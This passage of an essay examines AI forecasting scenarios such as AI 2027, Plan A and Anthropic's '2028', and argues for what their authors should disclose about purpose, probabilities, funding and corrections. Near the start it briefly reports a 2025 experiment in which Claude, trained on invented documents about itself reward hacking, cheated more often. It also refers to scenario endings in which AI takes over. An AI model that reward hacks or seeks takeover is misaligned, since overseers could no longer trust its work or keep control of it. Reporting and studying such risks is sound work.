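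Whether AI is a race is also disputed. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) accepts that companies and governments are hurrying and say they are racing, but argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish competitor. The race ending of AI 2027 supports her argument, since both countries hurry and both lose everything. A reader who believed the whole plot would conclude that winning is worthless. The danger is that readers will believe the first half, in which small leads decide the balance of power, but reject the second, in which the winner's AI takes over.

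The AI Futures Project has published a detailed reply to a different version of the objection, that AI systems may learn to misbehave from stories about misbehaving AI. The reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents describing how Claude cheats on its tasks, a behaviour known as reward hacking. That version cheated more often than one trained on documents describing an honest Claude, but the difference largely disappeared after further training aimed at the model's behaviour.

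The team infers that later training matters more than what a model has read, and says one more story is "a drop in the ocean" of training data. A commenter doubted that this holds in unusual situations, where a model might fall back on characters it has read about. The reply is persuasive about a single story's effect on AI systems, but it doesn't answer Marcus or Huang. A model learns from almost everything people have written, but a vice president may read only one or two scenarios about AI, so one story can influence him much more.

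Published predictions can influence the events they describe, and the fall in share prices after the Citrini memo is probably an example. But people can't yet tell whether stories about an AI race have made governments or companies move faster. That worry is reasonable, but it is based on an argument about incentives and a few public remarks, such as Vance's.

### Why a persuader might want to be right

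Wanting to persuade may also give forecasters a reason to be accurate, because people listen to forecasters who have been right before. Kokotajlo published the blog post *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. When Scott Alexander introduced AI 2027 on Astral Codex Ten, he cited the old post as a main reason to take the new scenario seriously, writing that someone who missed the date might mistake it for a garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 post. An activist without that record could have written the same scenario and reached far fewer people.

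A persuader with a record to protect has a reason not to exaggerate, at least about claims that people can soon check. AI 2027 also invited bets against its forecasts. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not become a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate by April 2028 than Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He pays $800 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right. The possible judges include Tetlock.

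At those odds, Kokotajlo's side profits on average if AI 2027 has more than a one-in-nine chance of matching the older post. The team complained in its announcement that the bet was "basically giving money away to Jan". The remark may be partly a joke, but taken literally it means someone on the team put the chance below one in nine, which is more than readers usually learn about an author's confidence from a story.

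Concrete claims also attract opponents, as AI 2027 was meant to. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth offering even when each one is unlikely. Lunt published a rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, because he thought AI 2027 was far off the mark and wanted his disagreement on record before events could prove him right. Detail therefore makes a story seem more likely to readers who are carried along by it, but it also gives sceptics more to test.

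Writing out a story can also correct its author's thinking. When the AI Futures Project wrote out Plan A, it found that the plan needed a crash programme for inspection technology. Because the group wanted to persuade people, it had a reason to look for such gaps before critics did.

The strength of these incentives depends on timing. A forecaster who expects a catastrophe in 2028 and wants a law passed in 2027 has little to lose from being proved wrong in 2029, and may sincerely think that reducing the risk is well worth a damaged reputation. The AI Futures Project had trouble finding varied bets for a related reason. Most people who offered one wanted to bet on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, so ten such bets would test the team's judgement little more than one would. The project instead asked for conditional bets about what would follow if the explosion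 happened.

A forecaster's record can also mislead. Jessica, who interviewed Huang, pointed out that anyone who makes enough predictions will get some right, and that a forecaster can hide old mistakes with new ones. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance to each of ten events, of which five happen, and then give 70% to each of ten nearly certain events, of which nine happen. Fourteen of the twenty events happened, exactly 70%, so the record looks perfectly calibrated although neither set of forecasts was good.

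The railway and bridge projects are the best evidence against relying on reputation to keep forecasts accurate. Promoters needed politicians to believe their estimates, and every finished project showed how wrong its estimate had been. Yet the bias persisted, presumably because the people who approved the next project didn't hold the last one against it. A wish to persuade encourages accuracy only when the audience checks and remembers. AI 2027 had readers who checked, and some who bet on the result. The executives who had told Washington for years that America must win a race faced much less scrutiny, since nobody can score that claim for accuracy.

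## What scenario authors should disclose

Readers can check a scenario only if they know what its authors were claiming. The six AI scenarios differ widely in how much their authors disclosed. The first table lists what the authors told readers about each one, in the text or soon afterwards.

| Scenario | Stated purpose | Probability given | Policies endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, *AI Scenarios 2030* | Help policymakers plan | None | None |
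| Centre for Future Generations (CFG), five scenarios | Inform decisions under deep uncertainty | None for any scenario or ending | None in the stories, twenty in a follow-up |
| AI 2027 | Predictive accuracy | 2027 as the likeliest year, nothing for either ending | The vote to slow down |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Recommend a course of action | 5–20% for the plan or something like it, in an interview | The plan itself and some smaller steps |
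| Anthropic, *2028* | Secure a lead for democracies | None for either future | Three requests to Washington |
| Citrini Research memo | Model a neglected risk | None | None in the memo, but one author backed an AI tax two days later |

Scenarios state their purpose, usually in plain words. The Government Office for Science prints "This is not a statement of policy" above its foreword. The Centre for Future Generations calls its scenarios "not predictive", and the paper edition, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), offers them as a map of plausible futures.

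Scenario authors say much less about probabilities than about their purpose. None of the six scenarios was published with a probability for each ending. Kokotajlo came closest when he gave the chance of a catastrophe under Plan A in a podcast recorded almost three weeks after the scenario came out, which Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise. Stating a probability exposes an author to more criticism than stating a purpose. Some authors also object to such numbers on principle, as the modellers behind RCP8.5 did.

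The second table covers what lay behind the stories and what the authors did after writing them.

| Scenario | Assumptions the authors declared | Funding and interests | Corrections and changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government | No new UK government policy | A public body that consulted staff at Google DeepMind and IBM, among others | A new edition with an annex on what changed |
| CFG | A list at the start of a scenario | A think tank that produces foresight for governments | An ending added after experts commented on drafts |
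| AI 2027 | Optimistic technical assumptions in the slowdown ending | Donations; one manager also helped run an AI venture fund | A dated note on the title year, published grades, payments for errors |
| Plan A | Wise American decisions | Donations to the same organisation | Second thoughts in interviews |
| Anthropic | Transformative AI by 2028 in both futures, as a forecast | Sells models that compete with Chinese ones | Later essays that changed the argument |
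| Citrini | AI keeps improving | Short positions and chip shares, which reporters described after the sell-off | Clarifications in interviews |

The Centre for Future Generations handles assumptions well. Before telling the story of its Plateau scenario, it lists what has to be true, including that private funding for huge training runs dries up and that companies take years to build AI into complex work. A reader who doubts that investors will lose interest can immediately see which scenario to discount. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post for Plan A asked for the same treatment of the plan's politics, even if it was "nothing more than listing the assumptions the paper relies on".

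Plan A makes an assumption that is easy to miss, that superintelligence soon follows the 2040 handover of power. Scott Alexander writes on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, that this timing is "just for narrative flow", and that if the AI systems then asked for until 2100 to be sure of safety, people should give them that time. The year in the title is therefore partly a storytelling device.

Scenario authors' interests are often public but disclosed away from the scenario itself. The AI Futures Project names the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "a major individual donor" as its main sources of money. In a September 2025 update on the fundraising site Manifund, it reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors, so about two-thirds of that money came from individuals whom the update didn't identify. The *About Us* page that accompanied AI 2027 also discloses that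 Jonas Vollmer, then the project's chief operating officer, helped to manage Macroscopic Ventures, an AI venture fund and charitable foundation. These facts don't undermine the forecast, but few readers of the scenario will have looked for them.

Scenario authors should also disclose their confidence where readers will see it. AI 2027 explains in its first footnote that its authors' median dates are later than the story's. On a separate page about the team, they call April 2027 the last point in the story that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Max Harms, in his essay for MIRI, predicted that people would look back and think the scenario too fast, and wished the authors had made the warning more visible.

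### Norms from elsewhere

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., the critic of RCP8.5, described several roles that experts can play in politics. An issue advocate tries to narrow a decision-maker's options, usually to the one the advocate prefers. An honest broker tries to widen the options or make clear what each would involve. Pielke considers both roles legitimate but objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts claim to report only the science while using it to promote a policy.

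Anthropic's *2028* and Plan A are open advocacy under Pielke's scheme, and the British scenarios come close to honest brokering. The Centre for Future Generations moved openly from brokering to advocacy when it turned its futures into twenty recommendations. Its press release is more doubtful, because it presented the impossibility of business as usual as a finding and then called for more foresight. AI 2027 is harder to place, since its authors endorse one vote and otherwise claim only to predict. The scheme is difficult to apply in such cases because stealth depends on intentions, which outsiders can't see, though they can see whether an author has stated a policy preference.

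Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the guide *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) to help writers show readers how far to trust a conclusion. He asks writers to open with their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most, and say throughout how confident they are and what support they have. Writers may rely on a hunch as long as readers know that it is one.

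Confidence levels are hard to convey in a story, because a narrator reports a near-certainty and a wild guess in the same tone. Notes can help by stating how sure the writers are. In the footnotes to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project writes that it is "not at all confident" about the type of contract through which the Pentagon pays OpenBrain, and that it chose one to be concrete. In another note, it calls the fourfold speedup in research an "uncertain best guess". Readers learn more from the notes about the group's confidence in a procurement contract than about its confidence in either ending.

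The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, summarises the evidence on general-purpose AI for the governments that back it and states that it recommends no particular policy. This disclaimer is more credible because about thirty countries that disagree about how to regulate AI nominated people to the report's advisory panel. A small team whose members share similar views could copy the disclaimer but would lack that check.

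American financial regulators have gone further than any of these. In 2003, after investigators found that analysts had privately ridiculed shares they were recommending in public, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Analyst Certification. An analyst at a brokerage must certify that a research report accurately reflects their personal views and disclose whether their pay depended on those views. FINRA, the industry's own regulator, requires firms to disclose analysts' holdings in the companies they cover and to explain the method and risks behind a price target. Firms must also show their earlier ratings on a chart of the share price and state what proportion of companies they rate as worth buying, so readers can discount a firm that recommends nearly everything.

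These rules apply to brokers and dealers, and generally don't cover a firm that only publishes a newsletter, as Citrini does. But the certificate is a useful test for any scenario. One of AI 2027's authors could have certified that 2027 was the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but not that they expected it to have happened by then.

### Six disclosures

Together, these norms suggest a few things that scenario authors should tell readers. Each disclosure would have made a difference in at least one of the six cases.

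1. What the scenario is for, and which parts are forecasts, assumptions or recommendations. A mark beside each event in Plan A would have shown whether the authors expect American voters to keep the deal through the elections of 2032 and 2036 or simply assume it.
2. How likely the story is, and how likely each ending is after the decision that leads to it, or else the reason for giving no number. Anthropic would have had to estimate the chance of a 12–24 month American lead with its three requests and without them. Legislators could then have seen whether the company thought the requests added ten percentage points or sixty.
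3. What the author made true by fiat, and which obvious futures are missing. The essay *LessDoom* complains that AI 2027 has no ending in which an American slowdown lets Chinese laboratories win, which its writer considers the main cost of slowing down. The authors could have said how likely they thought that outcome was without writing a third ending.
4. Which relevant policies the author already supports. The Centre for Future Generations was arguing for a "CERN for AI" while it drafted its scenarios. A note at the start would have prompted readers to ask whether the choice of futures favoured that proposal.
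5. Who paid for the work, who stands to gain from it, and who helped. One line in Citrini's preface about Alap Shah's short positions would have reached investors on Sunday, before the market opened.
6. What has changed since publication, with dates. If AI 2027 had carried a public log with both the modal and the median year at each revision, reporters in January 2026 could have compared like with like.

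### A new opening for AI 2027

AI 2027 is a good scenario to try this on because its authors have disclosed most of these things somewhere. In the opening, the AI Futures Project calls the story a "best guess" and says it isn't a recommendation. The disclosure below is invented, but it draws on the authors' notes and interviews. The blanks are for numbers that only they could supply.

> This story is a forecast in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. We think that is the most likely year, though each of us thinks it will more likely than not happen later. We wrote the race ending by asking at each step what would probably happen next. We wrote the slowdown ending by choosing a good outcome and looking for the most likely way to reach it. We think the chance that people stay in control is __% if the committee votes to slow down and __% if it votes to race. We left out wars, market crashes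 and other shocks that were each unlikely, but at least one will probably happen, and most would slow AI down. We would vote to slow down, but we don't endorse many of the other choices in either ending. We chose to write a story partly because people are more likely to finish one and to feel that the danger is real. Our policy proposals will come later. Charitable donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pay for our work. Our chief operating officer also helps to manage an AI venture fund. Some of the people we quote in praise of this scenario commented on drafts of it. We will list changes to our forecasts here, with their dates.

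The two blanks matter most. In the earlier invented example of 100 worlds, 10 of the 40 slowdowns went well and 3 of the 60 races did, so the authors would fill in the blanks with 25% and 5%. Readers would learn that the authors thought slowing down was much better than racing but still expected it to fail. If the authors disagreed among themselves, they could give a range or one number each.

The notice would have had drawbacks for the authors. Its first paragraph undercuts the title, and it would have made the hopeful ending less comforting before anyone had read it. But the authors had already published nearly all of this information elsewhere, so the notice would mostly have meant that more people saw it.

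### Readers who ignore the label

A clear label has no effect on people who never read it, and it can fail to prevent a reaction even among people who do. Fortune (2026) opened its report on the Citrini memo by calling it a "highly speculative piece of financial fiction", and added that it had gripped Wall Street for a week. Traders who expected other people to react had reason to sell even if they had read the label.

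Labels work better when they are part of what people repeat. Semafor briefly described both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios. It called AI 2027 a "gloomy prediction" that humanity "doesn't make it", leaving out the scenario's second ending, but correctly reported that the group advocates cooperation between the United States and China in Plan A. Plan A has the word "plan" in its title, and the group had called it a recommendation from the start. One article is weak evidence, but it suggests stating the purpose in the title, the summary and the caption of any chart that people are likely to share.

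### When disclosure makes advice worse

Declaring an interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in several jars. The estimators saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, and earned more for accurate answers. Each had an adviser, another student who could examine the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

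| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| From high estimates, without disclosure | about $20 | about $17 |
| From high estimates, with disclosure | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, by about $6 instead of about $3. But their advisers had raised the advice by about $4, so the final estimates were higher than with no disclosure. The estimators earned less and the advisers earned more. The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and may feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

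A scenario author who has called the story advocacy could likewise feel free to make it as frightening as possible. The experiment is a strong argument against relying on a declaration of interests alone. However, its advisers were strangers with no reputation to lose, and the estimators learned only which way the advice was likely to be biased. If the advisers had also had to report their own honest estimate of the jar, they could have exaggerated only by lying outright. The probabilities on the list and the analyst's certificate serve the same purpose as such an estimate.

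Independent estimates help too. The AI Futures Project credits a separate firm, FutureSearch, with independent forecasts for its work on timelines, takeoff and revenue, which gave readers a second opinion on some of the numbers. The group also offered $100 to anyone who found an error, and at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about an important forecast enough that it would have written the story substantially differently. These small rewards encourage a kind of checking that Cain's estimators had no way to do.

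### Does admitting advocacy cost credibility?

Authors may fear that stating a policy preference will make people dismiss their forecasts. John Kotcher and colleagues tested a similar concern about scientists in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They randomly assigned 1,235 Americans to read one of six Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist, ranging from a plain report of a finding to support for a specific policy. Readers rated the scientist as about equally credible in five of the six versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. They rated him as less credible when he called for more nuclear power plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions.

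This is encouraging for authors who would like to be open, but the scientist wrote only one short post, and he wasn't asking readers to believe a forecast that supported his policy. The nuclear result also suggests that the loss of credibility depends on the policy. An AI forecaster might lose no credibility by calling for transparency laws but lose a good deal in Washington by calling for a treaty with Beijing. Researchers could test the effect of disclosure by giving people the same extract from AI 2027 with and without the sentence in which the authors say they prefer the vote to slow down, and then asking how credible the authors are and how likely the story is.

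An undisclosed interest looks worse if people find out about it later. Shah's short positions, for example, became news only after the market had fallen, when they looked much worse than they would have in the preface.

### What an open advocate owes

An open advocate owes readers less than a forecaster does in one respect, because a company that announces its policy objective needn't write a scenario in which its policy fails. Anthropic still discloses what its essay leaves out. It needed only one sentence to name resilience, meaning which countries stay politically stable as AI changes their economies, as an important part of the competition and to say that the essay won't focus on it.

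A forecast needs a stated basis and odds even in a document labeled as advocacy. The 12–24 month lead that Anthropic describes, for example, is a forecast of what a policy would achieve, so it needs both, just as the dates in AI 2027 do.

Writers who openly advocate a position also have more reason than most to declare their interests. Anthropic uses its own model, Mythos Preview, as evidence that action is urgent, and mentions that the model helped Firefox fix almost 20 times its usual monthly number of security bugs. The evidence may be sound, but the paper also advertises Anthropic's product to the legislators the company is lobbying. A sentence acknowledging this would hardly have weakened the company's case.

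Someone who claims only to forecast has a greater duty than an advocate to disclose their probabilities and their forecasting record. Readers tend to argue with an advocate, but they are more likely to accept a forecaster's dates without checking.

### Publishers and journalists

Publishers decide which disclosures stay with a scenario when people share it. Citrini printed invented headlines under the names of real news organisations. A reader who received a screenshot of one would not have had the preface, so each headline needed the word "fictional" beside it.

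Publishers should also explain their relationship to the people who praise a work. AI 2027's website displays a recommendation from Yoshua Bengio, and a separate page about the team thanks him for reviewing the text. His praise can still be sincere, and reviewing the text didn't stop Gary Marcus from becoming one of the scenario's sharpest critics. The reviewers also included Daan Juijn, a co-author of the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, so anyone who cites those scenarios as independent support for AI 2027 should know that the two projects had some contact.

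A disclosure can be brief. When Alexander discusses technology for inspecting data centres in his essay on Plan A, he mentions in brackets that he recently recommended grants to organisations building it.

Journalists can do much to make a scenario's purpose clear by choosing the right verb. An author may predict, imagine, or recommend an event, and "warns" can mean any of these. Axios, which disclosed that it saw Plan A before publication, called it a "warning" in the headline and, more accurately, a "prescription" in the first sentence. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) identified Shah as an investment firm's chief investment officer alongside his call for an AI tax. Reporters who interview an author from an investment firm should also ask whether the firm has bet on the outcome and print the answer next to the argument.
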